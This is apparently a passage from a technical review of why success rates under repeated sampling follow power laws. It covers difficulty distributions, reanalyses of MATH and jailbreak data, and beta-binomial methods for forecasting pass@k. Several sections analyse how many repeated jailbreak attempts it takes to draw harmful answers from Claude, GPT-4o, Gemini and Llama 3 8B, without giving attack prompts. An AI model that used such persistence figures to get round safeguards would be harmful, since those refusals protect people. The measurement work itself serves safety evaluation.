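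In practice, experimenters cap the number of attempts. With a cap of 10,000, an experimenter who stops at the first success makes just under ten attempts per problem on average under the uniform distribution. When the exponent b is below 1, the average number of attempts depends much more on the cap. It grows roughly as the cap raised to the power 1 − b, so with b = 0.3, raising the cap tenfold leads to about five times as many attempts and halves the failure rate.

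All the exponents fitted to the 2024 data were below 1, so the average number of attempts under these fitted models is infinite. In a real, finite set of solvable problems the average is finite, but it depends largely on the few hardest problems, whose success rates are the least certain.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The underlying mathematics is much older than language models. For any positive r,

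x^(−r) = [1 / Γ(r)] × ∫ p^(r−1) × e^(−px) dp, for p from 0 to infinity

so every power law is a weighted sum of exponentials. Schaeffer and colleagues present this as a known result, citing among others a 2006 paper by Bochud and Challet on approximating power laws with exponentials.

Psychologists had argued over the same effect for decades. People get faster and more accurate with practice, and many researchers held that the improvement follows a "power law of practice". Researchers made similar claims about forgetting. But most published curves were averages, and Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individual learners' curves looked exponential. If so, the power law might be an artefact of averaging people who learn at different speeds.

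*Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives proofs for some common cases. Each student's probability of error after study time t is e^(−μt), where the learning rate μ differs from student to student. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions over the positive numbers) with shape a and scale s, the average error is exactly (1 + st)^(−a). This result already appeared in William Feller's 1966 probability textbook. If the rates are uniform starting at zero, or follow one half of a bell curve, the average error is proportional to 1/t for large t. The average is exactly exponential only if all students learn at the same rate. If a selection test has removed the slowest learners, the power law can disappear, just as it does for problems with p bounded away from zero.

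In simulations with 20 learning episodes and widely varying rates, a power function fitted the averaged curve better than an exponential once there were more than a few students. The analysis also covers a single student learning many items of unequal difficulty, such as the words of a foreign language. This case is the closest match to repeated sampling, in which one model attempts many problems.

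Some researchers replied that individual forgetting curves also follow power functions better than exponentials. Averaging can produce a power law, but that does not show that it produced every observed one. In research on practice, *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes the early power law as an artefact of averaging over participants. In a clear majority of the experimental settings, however, it favours a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start, over the simple exponential.

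The term "artefact" fits language models less well than it fits the psychology of learning. Psychologists wanted to know how one person learns, and the average misled them. Someone who wants to know how many problems in a set a model will solve needs the average itself. In that case the power law is a real property of the set, though it doesn't describe the model's attempts at any one problem.

### Levi's model of repeated sampling

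The first application to the language-model data was Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (October 2024), four months before Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. Levi imagined a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a failure probability that varies from problem to problem. Levi took these probabilities from a beta distribution and derived the same gamma-function formula and power law, except that the two parameters swap roles because Levi's p is the probability of failure. Levi also multiplied pass@k by a constant ceiling, to allow for models that never reach 100%.

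Levi fitted this formula to several of Brown and colleagues' coverage curves and found that it matched them well. In the notation used here, α was typically about 0.35 and β between 2 and 20, which corresponds to average single-attempt success rates between about 2% and 15%. Curves from a small image-generating network, which had to reproduce its training pictures to within a set error, were also consistent with the predictions.

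These fits used the averaged curves, so the spread of difficulty was inferred rather than measured. Levi pointed out that the failure curve is a Laplace transform of the difficulty distribution, a mathematical operation that can be reversed. In principle, the whole distribution could be recovered from the curve, but only if the curve were known exactly at every k. Singh and Singh's pairs of distributions give identical results up to 64 attempts but different results after that, which shows that a finite part of the curve can fit more than one distribution.

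Levi's paper also gives another explanation that fits almost as well, in which all problems are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so each new one adds less than the last. Levi counted the i-th attempt as i^(−κ) of an independent one, where κ sets how quickly repeated attempts lose their value. With κ = 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 19 independent ones, and 10,000 count as about 199. This version also came close to the measured curves at large k, without any differences in difficulty. The averaged curve therefore can't show which explanation is right. But on any single problem, the failure rate should fall exponentially if problems differ in difficulty and attempts are independent, and more slowly if attempts are correlated.

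Even if unequal difficulty is the right explanation, it explains one power law by assuming another, in the left tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the tail arises because people who build test sets aim for a spread of difficulty, or because researchers are more likely to notice and publish striking patterns.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, links the tail to training instead. The paper studies a simple linear model whose targets are noisier for some inputs than for others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target lands close enough to the model's prediction. Very low success rates have two sources: inputs with extremely noisy targets and inputs with large prediction errors. Each source contributes its own power-law tail, and the one with the smaller exponent dominates at large k because it falls more slowly. More training data shrinks the prediction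 errors and raises the exponent of their tail, so the measured b rises until it reaches the limit set by the noise. After that, training still lowers the failure rate but no longer steepens the curve. Levi found this pattern in simulations and similar behaviour in two tests based on real data, one on disagreements between people labelling images and one on grade-school mathematics. A linear model is much simpler than a language model, but the result makes it plausible that b depends on the model's training as well as on the choice of problems.

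## Checking the explanation against data on individual problems

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the problems one at a time, whereas Levi had inferred the spread of difficulty from averaged curves. They ran no new experiments. They took seven Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems, 10,000 per problem, from Brown and colleagues' samples. They also took text-based attacks on seven models, with the same 159 harmful requests for each, from Hughes and colleagues' jailbreak records. Six of those models are commercial (versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini), and the seventh is Meta's Llama 3 8B.

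If unequal difficulty explains the power law, the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. Many problems should also have single-attempt success rates near zero, and the shape of the distribution there should match the slope of the averaged curve.

### Curves for single problems

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes for every problem, along with the average. The individual curves bend downwards and fall steeply, each at its own value of k, while the average stays close to a straight line. The jailbreak plots look similar. The individual curves are exponential even for Llama 3 8B, whose average does not follow a power law.

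This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimator produces much of the result. With c successes in n attempts, the estimated failure rate over k attempts is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is very close to (1 − c/n)^k when k is much smaller than n. The plotted curve is therefore roughly exponential regardless of the order of the successes. A model that solved a problem 100 times in its first 1,000 attempts and in none of the next 9,000 would get the same curve as one whose 100 successes were scattered over all 10,000.

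This hardly matters for the Pythia data, since the sampling procedure makes the attempts independent. Readers can check this in the samples that Brown and colleagues released, which mark each attempt as correct or incorrect, across 525 problems and 13 models. If the attempts are independent, the success counts in two halves of the record should differ only by chance.

### The measured spread of difficulty

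The histograms of success rates are stronger evidence. A problem with p = 0.01 yields about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, give or take 10, so chance cannot produce measured rates that differ by factors of a hundred. In the alternative in Levi's paper, all problems are equally hard and repeated attempts lose their value. Every problem should then have produced a similar number of successes, so the histograms count strongly against this alternative for the Pythia models.

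To describe the histograms, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Kumaraswamy distribution, the close relative of the beta, with a third parameter for the highest possible success rate. Writing h for that ceiling, the density is

f(p) = (αβ / h^α) × p^(α−1) × (1 − (p/h)^α)^(β−1), for p between 0 and h

They found the ceiling critical for a good fit. The standard distribution runs all the way up to 1, while the highest rate in most of the data was nearer 0.01 or 0.1. The ceiling does not affect the exponent. As with the uniform distribution from 0 to 0.1, it only delays the curve, by a factor of about 100 for a ceiling of 0.01. (The paper's text names the Kumaraswamy distribution and the caption of the same figure names the beta-binomial. Near zero both densities behave like p^(α−1), so the exponent means the same thing in either case.)

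Schaeffer and colleagues show the fit as dashed lines over the histograms, without a numerical test. To fit these lines, they sorted the measured success rates into bins and chose the parameters that best matched the number of problems in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later reported that this method exaggerates the left tail. They simulated 10,000 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each. The binned fit showed a surplus of hard problems that did not exist. They also called the estimate of the ceiling unprincipled, because it borrows a formula meant for the uniform distribution, and found that including a ceiling did not improve predictions.

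The method exaggerates left tails, which is awkward because the study's main finding is a left tail. Whatever the fitting method, the raw counts show that many problems have very low success rates, but the fitted values of α are less certain.

### Two routes to the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues then estimated the exponent b in two ways, each using all the data. They fitted a straight line to the averaged curve, which is the usual method, and they also calculated b from the fitted difficulty distribution. The two estimates agreed closely for the Pythia models and less well for the jailbreaks.

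How much this agreement means depends on how the second estimate was made, and the paper describes two procedures. In a diagram, the fitted distribution is used to simulate pass@k at many values of k, and the exponent comes from a straight line fitted to the simulated curve. In the text, the exponent comes directly from the distribution, which would mean reading off α. The first procedure nearly guarantees agreement, because the averaged curve and the distribution come from the same success counts, so a distribution that matches the counts must reproduce the curve over the same range of k. Agreement would mean more under the second procedure, because α describes the density near zero and could easily differ from the slope at the budgets used in the experiments.

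It is a theorem that a power-law left tail produces a power-law curve, but whether real problem sets have such a tail must be checked against data. The success rates in the Pythia data could have clustered around one value or split into easy problems and impossible ones, and the reanalysis mainly established that they did neither. A good match to the averaged curve establishes much less, since Levi got one by adjusting two parameters without using results on individual problems. A stricter check would fit the distribution to half of the attempts and compare the curve it predicts with the curve from the other half, preferably at larger k.

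### Why Llama 3 8B broke the pattern

The theory also has to explain why repeated jailbreaking of Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict, an exception Hughes and colleagues had already noticed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attacks drew at least one harmful answer to each of the 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts. The model's distribution of success rates had no left tail, so there were no requests with very low success rates to slow the rise of the average.

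Suppose the most resistant request had a success rate of 0.002 per attempt. The chance that it is still unanswered would be 13.5% after 1,000 attempts and 0.0045% after 5,000, a 3,000-fold drop. The average over all requests can be no higher than this at either point. A power law with b = 0.5 would fall by a factor of only 2.2 over the same range. The averaged curve therefore has to bend away from any straight line on logarithmic axes.

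The explanation is partly circular, because "every request succeeded" and "the failure rate reached zero" are the same fact, and a power law never reaches zero. Complete success also does not rule out a left tail. If −log(ASR@k) were 3.6/k, a power law with b = 1, the expected number of requests still unanswered after 10,000 attempts would be 0.06 out of 159, so every request would almost certainly succeed in that case too. The real evidence is the bend in the curve before it reaches zero, but few requests are still unanswered by then to determine its shape.

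The comparison with the other models is more convincing, because all seven were tested on the same 159 requests and six of them showed a tail. In their plain-language summary, Schaeffer and colleagues extend the explanation to any model or task that lacks enough very hard problems. One exception among the fourteen combinations of model and test that they examined is little evidence for such a general claim. Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH could provide a second case, since it was the worst fit in Brown and colleagues' study and its samples are public. The reanalysis covered only the Pythia models on MATH, so it did not check whether the difficulty distribution also explains that misfit.

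### Jailbreak records that end at the first success

Unlike the Pythia data, the jailbreak data have a sampling flaw. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attack succeeded or after 10,000 attempts, and they drew the attempts in batches of 60. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues say this is probably why the two exponents agree less well for the jailbreaks. They call it a second-order correction that does not affect their theorems.

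The flaw doesn't affect the theorems, but it removes much of the information about individual requests. Ignoring the batches, each successful request yields only T, the number of the attempt on which it first succeeded, and 1/T is a very noisy estimate of the true success rate p. If p is 0.001 (0.1%), there is a 90% chance that T is between about 50 and 3,000, which gives estimates between 2% and 0.03%. The estimate is also too high on average, because the mean of 1/T is p × log(1/p)/(1 − p), which is nearly seven times the true rate when p = 0.001. The problem is worst for Llama 3 8B, because a request that succeeds in the first batch provides data from at most 60 attempts.

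Comparing exponents here is also a problem because the histogram of measured rates contains the same information as the averaged curve. A request's measured rate 1/T is below 1/k exactly when it needed more than k attempts, so the share of such requests is the failure rate at k. Agreement between the two exponents would therefore not independently support the theory, and disagreement would mostly reflect the fitting methods.

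As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a beta-negative-binomial distribution, which models the number of failures before a success, with a correction for the cap on attempts. Their appendix derives the formula but gives no refitted exponents, so their explanation for the poorer agreement remains untested. The new formula might help less than they hope, because for a request that first succeeds on attempt T, the binomial and negative binomial probabilities both equal p × (1 − p)^(T−1) up to a constant that does not involve the parameters. A binomial fit that used each request's own number of attempts would therefore give the same α. The stopping rule is a problem for methods that treat each measured rate as exact, as the binned fit does.

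### The part of the tail below 1 in 10,000

Even the Pythia data don't reliably cover the lowest success probabilities, which matter most. In 10,000 attempts, a problem with p = 1/10,000 has a 37% chance of no successes, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out more generally that tasks with identical success probabilities can have different measured rates after a limited number of attempts. The shape of these histograms is partly noise at the low end, where one success more or less moves a problem a long way on a logarithmic axis.

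Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they know how many problems have success rates below the measurable limit, but not what those rates are. They fit a distribution that puts the right share of problems below the limit, and its formula determines how the problems are spread there. According to the published power-law fits, about 95 of the 128 problems are still unsolved after 10,000 attempts with Pythia 70M, and about 16 with Pythia 12B.

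Those 16 problems could have very different success rates or similar ones. If each has a success rate of 1 in 100,000, Pythia 12B would solve practically all of them within a million attempts. If the fitted power law continues, about three would remain unsolved. If they are impossible for the model, all 16 would remain unsolved. The three cases look almost the same up to 10,000 attempts. The theorem used to infer a left tail from a power law cannot show which case is true, because it assumes that no fraction of the problems is impossible.

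### Whether the theorem applies to the fitted range

Both theorems describe the limit of large k, where failures are rare and −log(pass@k) nearly equals the failure rate. The published constants a and b can be used to check whether 10,000 attempts is large enough. Except for b, every figure in the table is calculated from those fits at k = 10,000. The last column is the exponent at which the failure rate itself is falling at that point, which equals b × L/(e^L − 1), where L is −log(pass@k).

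| Model and test | −log(pass@k) | Failure rate | Fitted b | Exponent of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, MATH | 1.34 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B, MATH | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B, MATH | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, jailbreaks | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini, jailbreaks | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

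For Pythia 70M, with a fitted success rate of 26%, the theorem's conditions clearly do not hold. Its −log(pass@k) is almost twice its failure rate, and the two quantities fall at very different speeds. For Pythia 12B, with a fitted success rate of 87%, they nearly agree. But its line was fitted from the first attempt onwards, and the two quantities come within 10% of each other only after about 3,800 attempts, so even for the best Pythia model the theorem does not apply to most of the fitted range.

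A straight line can still appear there, but its slope may differ from the tail's exponent. For a beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 20, the exact formula gives −log(pass@k) values of 4.06, 2.01, 0.76, 0.29 and 0.12 at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, quite close to the fitted curve for Pythia 12B. The exponents between neighbouring values are 0.31, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.38. They average 0.38 and have not yet settled at the tail's exponent of 0.35.

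Raising β to 2,000 makes every problem much harder but leaves α unchanged, and the average exponent over the same budgets drops to 0.26. A weak Pythia model and a strong one could therefore have the same tail exponent but quite different fitted values of b. There is little reason to expect α to equal the fitted b for the weaker Pythia models, so the close agreement between the two estimates of the exponent suggests that the second came from curves simulated over the same budgets.

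### Where the tails might come from

Schaeffer and colleagues conjectured that the tails could come from benchmarks being deliberately designed with a spread of difficulty, or from selection bias towards striking patterns.

Benchmark design can't fully explain the power laws. All the models were given the same 159 harmful requests, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a thick tail and Llama 3 8B did not. The Pythia models were all given the same 128 MATH problems, and their fitted b ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. Success rates depend on both the problem and the model, so a designer who aims for a spread of difficulty controls only one of these two factors. A wide spread is also not enough to produce a power law, as the reciprocal distribution shows.

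The way designers select problems can change the exponent. If they keep a problem with a probability that shrinks like p^s near zero, the density near zero changes from p^(b−1) to p^(b+s−1), and the exponent rises from b to b + s. Discarding half of the hardest problems at random, however, changes only the constant in front of the power law. Discarding every problem that a model fails to solve in 10,000 attempts removes most of the tail for that model, though perhaps not for a weaker one.

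To test the design conjecture, researchers could draw tasks at random from a natural source, such as all the issues reported to a group of software projects, and compare the left tail with that of a curated benchmark. They would need many tasks as well as many attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* explains that more attempts can make the estimate of the average success rate on a benchmark's own tasks as precise as desired, but leave the distribution in the wider population unknown. If the random sample had the same kind of tail as the benchmark for the same model, deliberate design would be an unlikely cause.

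Selection bias needs a different test, in which researchers name the models and problem sets in advance and publish every curve, straight or not. The 2024 groups did report their exceptions, which is mildly reassuring. Selection bias could explain why power laws seem common in the literature, but not why a particular set of problems has a tail.

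## Tests of forecasts made from few samples

Measuring pass@k directly out to 10,000 attempts on 128 problems takes 1.28 million attempts, and the measurement must be repeated for each new model. Making 50 or 100 attempts at each problem and forecasting the rest of the curve takes far fewer attempts. Of the three main forecasting methods, one extends a straight line, and the other two fit a difficulty distribution and calculate pass@k from it.

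A small example shows the differences. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of eight problems. It fails twice on five of them, succeeds once on two and succeeds twice on one. The measured pass@1 is 25%, because four of the 16 attempts succeeded. Pass@2 is 37.5%, because the model solved three of the eight problems at least once. The unbiased estimator cannot give pass@k for k above 2, because k cannot exceed the number of attempts per problem.

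### Extending a straight line

The 2024 groups' formula gives a forecast in four steps:

1. Make n attempts at every problem.
2. Estimate pass@k for k from 1 to n with the unbiased estimator, and average over the problems.
3. Find the a and b that best fit log(−log(pass@k)) = log(a) − b × log(k), which is a straight line in log(k).
4. Put a larger k into pass@k = exp(−a × k^(−b)).

In the small data set, −log(pass@k) is 1.386 at one attempt and 0.981 at two. The line through these points has a = 1.386 and b = 0.50. Extending the line gives forecast success rates of 64% at ten attempts and 87% at 100.

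### Fitting the difficulty distribution in bins

The binned fit that Schaeffer and colleagues used for their histograms also works as a forecasting method:

1. Compute the measured success rate c/n of every problem.
2. Estimate the highest possible success rate as h = (n + 1)/n × the largest measured rate.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins on a logarithmic scale, with the lowest bin starting at 0, and count the problems in each bin. Call the counts N₁, N₂ and so on.
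4. Choose the α and β that maximise N₁ log(A₁) + N₂ log(A₂) + …, where A₁ is the area of the fitted density over the first bin, A₂ over the second, and so on.
5. Compute pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp with the fitted density f.

Fitting the beta density directly to the measured rates fails when a problem has no successes, because its measured rate is exactly 0, where the density is either zero or infinite unless α = 1. Binning the rates avoids this because the area under the density over a bin is always finite.

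The formula for h, the highest possible success rate, is less satisfactory because it gives a value above 1 if the model solves some problem on every attempt. For the eight problems, it gives 1.5. Kazdan and colleagues derived a way to fit h together with α and β without bins, although the calculation has large terms of alternating sign that nearly cancel. Including h probably added nothing to their forecasts, because a large β already makes high success rates rare.

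### Fitting the counts directly

The beta-binomial fit of Kazdan and colleagues never converts the counts into rates. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the probability of c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen problem is

P(c) = C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

The method has three steps:

1. Record c and n for every problem.
2. Multiply the probabilities P(c) of all the problems together, and find the α and β that make the product largest.
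3. Put them into the formula for the failure rate, B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

For a whole number k, the last formula is a simple product:

failure rate at k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors rise slowly towards 1 because the problems still unsolved after more attempts tend to be harder.

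With two attempts per problem, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes are

P(0) = β(β + 1)/D, P(1) = 2αβ/D, P(2) = α(α + 1)/D, where D = (α + β)(α + β + 1)

The observed shares were 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Setting α = 0.5 and β = 1.5 gives D = 6 and reproduces these shares exactly, so no other choice fits better. With more attempts an exact match is rare, and a computer searches for the best values. The failure rate is then 0.75 after one attempt, 0.75 × 2.5/3 = 0.625 after two, 0.336 after ten and 0.112 after 100. The forecast success rate is therefore 66% at ten attempts and 89% at 100.

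The forecast depends most on the five unsolved problems. Putting their measured success rate of zero into the single-problem formula would predict that they are never solved, so the forecast could never exceed 37.5%. The beta-binomial fit instead gives each of them an average success rate of α/(α + β + 2), or 12.5%. This estimate also depends on the number of attempts, so no successes in 1,000 attempts lowers it far more than none in two.

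Eight problems are far too few for a real forecast. If the model had succeeded once on one of the five unsolved problems, the best-fitting α would have risen from 0.5 to about 2.1, and the forecast failure rate at 100 attempts would have fallen from 11% to 0.2%.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true exponent of the left tail in real data, so estimates of it cannot be checked. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from power laws with exponents they chose. They kept only some of the problems and attempts, estimated b from what remained using both the straight-line and binned fits, and computed the relative error of each estimate, |estimated b − true b| / true b.

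The binned fit had roughly a tenth of the line's relative error. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that it needed two to four orders of magnitude less compute, so the line needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to be equally accurate. If the true exponent is 0.3, cutting the relative error from 50% to 5% could change the estimate from 0.45 to 0.315.

Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold should take 100 times as many. The upper end of that range, 10,000 times as many, suggests that the line also has a bias that more samples remove only slowly. The bias likely comes from the early part of the curve, whose slope can differ from the tail's exponent, as in the earlier example with α = 0.35 and β = 20.

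Testing the exponent is therefore a strict test of the line. A line with the wrong b can still predict pass@k fairly well some way beyond the data, because an error in a can partly offset the error in b. Most users want pass@k and don't need the exponent itself.

Artificial data can show whether a method recovers the right answer when its assumptions hold, and how many samples it needs. They can also reveal that a method fails even then, as in Kazdan and colleagues' simulation, where the binned fit produced too many hard problems. They can't show whether real problem sets meet the assumptions. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the binned fit did well even when they fitted a different family of distributions from the one that generated the data. This is reassuring, but the artificial curves were all power laws by design.

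### What is wrong with fitting the line

Kazdan and colleagues make four objections to the regression. One is that the points on the curve all come from the same counts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is exactly k/100 for every k up to 100, so these 100 points contain a single measurement. If the model had succeeded twice, the estimate would have doubled at k = 1 and risen from 50% to 75% at k = 50. Chance errors move neighbouring points together, so the points can lie on a smooth line that is in the wrong place. Ordinary regression treats them as separate measurements, which makes its error bars too narrow.

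Ordinary regression also gives the points equal weight, although some are much noisier than others. For one problem with success probability p and n attempts, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard deviations are 1 and 48 percentage points. Taking logarithms twice, as in the original formula, reduces this difference, but for the average over many such problems the last point is still about eight times as noisy as the first.

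Dependence and unequal noise waste information and make the error bars unreliable, but they do not in general bias the forecast, whereas a wrong formula can. Kazdan and colleagues point out that some data sets may not follow a power law, and even a true power law may appear only at large k. Their example is a failure rate of the form A × k^(−s) + B × k^(−t), where A is much larger than B and s is larger than t. The two terms are equal at k = (A/B)^(1/(s − t)), which is about 570 for the earlier case of 0.9 × k^(−0.8) + 0.02 × k^(−0.2). An experimenter who makes 100 attempts per problem sees mostly the first term, and a more careful regression will not reveal the second.

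This last objection also applies to the beta-binomial fit, because a single beta distribution has only one exponent in its left tail and so cannot reproduce both terms.

### The test on real data

Kazdan and colleagues then compared the three methods on three sets of recorded attempts. The MATH and CodeContests attempts came from Brown and colleagues, and the third set consisted of jailbreak attempts on harmful requests from AdvBench. Each set had 100 to 200 problems, and they tested three to six models on each. They gave each method a small part of the attempts and had it forecast pass@k for k up to 10,000. They scored the forecasts by mean squared error, treating the estimate from all 10,000 attempts per problem as the true value.

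The budgets ranged from just over ten attempts to 10,000 in total across the whole set of problems. Spread evenly over 128 problems, 10,000 attempts come to 78 per problem, so a forecast for k = 10,000 extrapolates to 128 times as many attempts per problem as the data contain. The smallest budgets allow less than one attempt per problem. Such data can be used to estimate the average success rate, α/(α + β), but not how success rates vary between problems. They therefore cannot determine α, and a good forecast at those budgets would be luck.

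Kazdan and colleagues' method had the lowest error at nearly every combination of budget and k. They plot the real-data errors as curves and heat maps instead of listing them, but they report in their appendix that, for some models, their method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Because the errors are squared, this means a typical error was about a third as large.

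The binned fit consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. This agrees with the surplus of hard problems in the simulation, since too thick a left tail leads to forecasts of too many failures. The cause is less clear. Kazdan and colleagues attribute the underestimate to bins that are wider at small success rates, but bins on a logarithmic scale are normally narrower there. Schaeffer and colleagues had used their fit only to estimate the slope, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecast pass@k.

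The jailbreak data may be incomplete. Kazdan and colleagues credit the data to Hughes and colleagues and describe 10,000 recorded attempts at every request. But Schaeffer and colleagues describe the text attacks by Hughes and colleagues as using HarmBench and stopping at the first success. If the AdvBench records also stop there, they do not contain the 10,000 attempts per request that the comparison needs for its true values. The MATH and CodeContests samples do not have this problem, but their measured values at k = 10,000 are noisy because each problem then counts only as solved or unsolved.

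### The wrong baseline

The straight line did worst, often forecasting success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues capped these forecasts at 100% before plotting them and computing the errors. The original formula cannot forecast a rate above 100%, because exp(−a × k^(−b)) stays below 1 for any k when a is positive.

The explanation lies in the equation they give for the regression. With s for the slope, it is

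−log(pass@k) = s × log(k) + c, or equivalently pass@k = e^(−c) × k^(−s)

The 2024 groups took the logarithm twice, but this equation takes it once, which makes the success rate itself a power of k. Success rises with k, so s is negative and the forecast grows without limit. The regression used for these forecasts must have differed from the original one, because a misprint in the equation would not explain the forecasts above 100%. A misprint would otherwise be plausible, since the loss function printed beside the equation mistakenly sums over problems instead of values of k.

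The eight problems show how much this matters.

| Method | Forecast at k = 10 | Forecast at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates put into the single-problem formula | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Original line, logarithm taken twice | 64% | 87% |
| Beta-binomial fit | 66% | 89% |
| Kazdan and colleagues' line, logarithm taken once | 96% | 370% |

The same thing happens with the published constants for Pythia 12B on MATH, which correspond to success rates of 1.6% at one attempt and 47% at 100. The line with a single logarithm through those two points passes 100% at about 280 attempts. At 10,000 attempts it reaches 1,370%, while the original formula gives 87%.

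Kazdan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that their method beats a formula that neither of the 2024 groups had used. The method may well beat the original line too, because dependent points, unequal noise and misleading early slopes affect both versions of the line, but the published plots don't show whether it does or by how much. Brown and colleagues' samples are public, so anyone could easily rerun the comparison with the original formula.

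The line and the binned fit used the same number of attempts on every problem, while Kazdan and colleagues combined the beta-binomial fit with a different way of choosing which problems to attempt. The main results therefore do not show how much the fit and the choice of problems each contributed.

### More attempts at the hardest problems

Easy problems contribute little to a forecast at large k. The model will almost certainly solve a problem within 100 attempts whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore make each new attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts, and break any remaining ties at random. This means they don't return to a solved problem until the model has solved all the others.

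The beta-binomial fit suits this scheme because it accepts a different n for each problem. It also works when earlier results determine which problem is attempted next, since the probability of the observed successes and failures depends on α and β in the same way as before. A method that treats measured rates as true rates would be unreliable here, because a problem solved on its second attempt and then set aside has a measured rate of 50%, which may be far from its true rate.

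To justify the scheme, Kazdan and colleagues work out the best allocation for a simpler estimator, the one that puts the measured rates into the single-problem formula. For one problem with n attempts, the variance of the estimated failure rate is approximately

k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n

For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum of these variances is smallest when each problem's share of the attempts is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2k−1). They conclude that harder problems should get priority and show that their scheme comes closer to this allocation than equal sampling does.

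The formula supports giving harder problems more attempts only until p falls to 1/(2k), where its value peaks. Problems harder than that should get fewer. For k = 1,000, the peak is at p = 0.0005. A problem with p = 0.005 should get about one twenty-ninth as many attempts as a problem at the peak, and a problem with p = 0.00001 about a quarter as many. An impossible problem should get none, because its measured rate is always zero and so has no variance. The scheme instead gives impossible problems as many attempts as other unsolved problems. This is hard to avoid, since an experimenter cannot know in advance which unsolved problems are impossible.

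Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the benefit of the scheme on their real data, so they turned to artificial sets. In one set of 100 problems, the model has a 0.3 chance of solving half of them on each attempt and can never solve the other half. The correct forecast for k = 1,000 is therefore 50%. Equal sampling gives too high a forecast, because a problem with no successes so far might be hard rather than impossible, and the error shrinks slowly as the budget grows. The adaptive scheme approached the correct forecast much faster. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, equal sampling gives each impossible problem 100 attempts. The adaptive scheme needs only about 170 attempts to get one success on every easy problem, which leaves about 197 for each impossible one.

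The advantage can be far greater when there are only a few hard problems. Another artificial set contained one problem with p = 0.0001, and the rest had success rates between 0.1 and 0.3. If such a set has 100 problems and the budget is 10,000 attempts, equal sampling gives the hard problem 100 attempts. Under the adaptive scheme, the other 99 problems need about 540 attempts in total to get one success each, which leaves up to about 9,400 for the hard one.

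The same arithmetic explains why the benefit was hard to see on real data. If the model quickly solves a tenth of the problems, setting them aside gives each of the rest at most 11% more attempts. When most problems are hard for the model, adaptive sampling is almost the same as equal sampling. Kazdan and colleagues found that adaptive sampling did at least as well as equal sampling on every artificial set they tried. Running the beta-binomial fit with both kinds of sampling and the same budget, on models that solve most of a set easily, would separate the contribution of the fit from that of adaptive sampling on real data.

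### Mixtures of beta distributions

One way to allow for a second term in the failure rate is to fit several beta distributions at once. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a weighted mixture of up to four. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, which add up to 1, then

failure rate at k = w₁ × B(α₁, β₁ + k)/B(α₁, β₁) + w₂ × B(α₂, β₂ + k)/B(α₂, β₂) + …

Each component contributes its own power law, and the one with the smallest α eventually dominates. A standard rule, the Bayesian information criterion, sets the number of components by rewarding a better fit and penalising extra parameters.

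They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per question. They fitted the mixture to a few of those attempts, forecast pass@k, and compared the forecast with the unbiased estimate from all 80. The table gives the average error at k = 60, in percentage points. "Plug-in" means putting the measured rates into the single-problem formula.

| Questions | Plug-in, 5 attempts each | Mixture, 5 attempts each | Plug-in, 20 attempts each | Mixture, 20 attempts each |
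|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests, 20 models | 12.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Five other mathematics contests, 4 models | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions, 4 models | 17.9 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The mixture helps most when there are many questions and few attempts at each. With at least k attempts per question, the ordinary unbiased estimator is more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using it instead.

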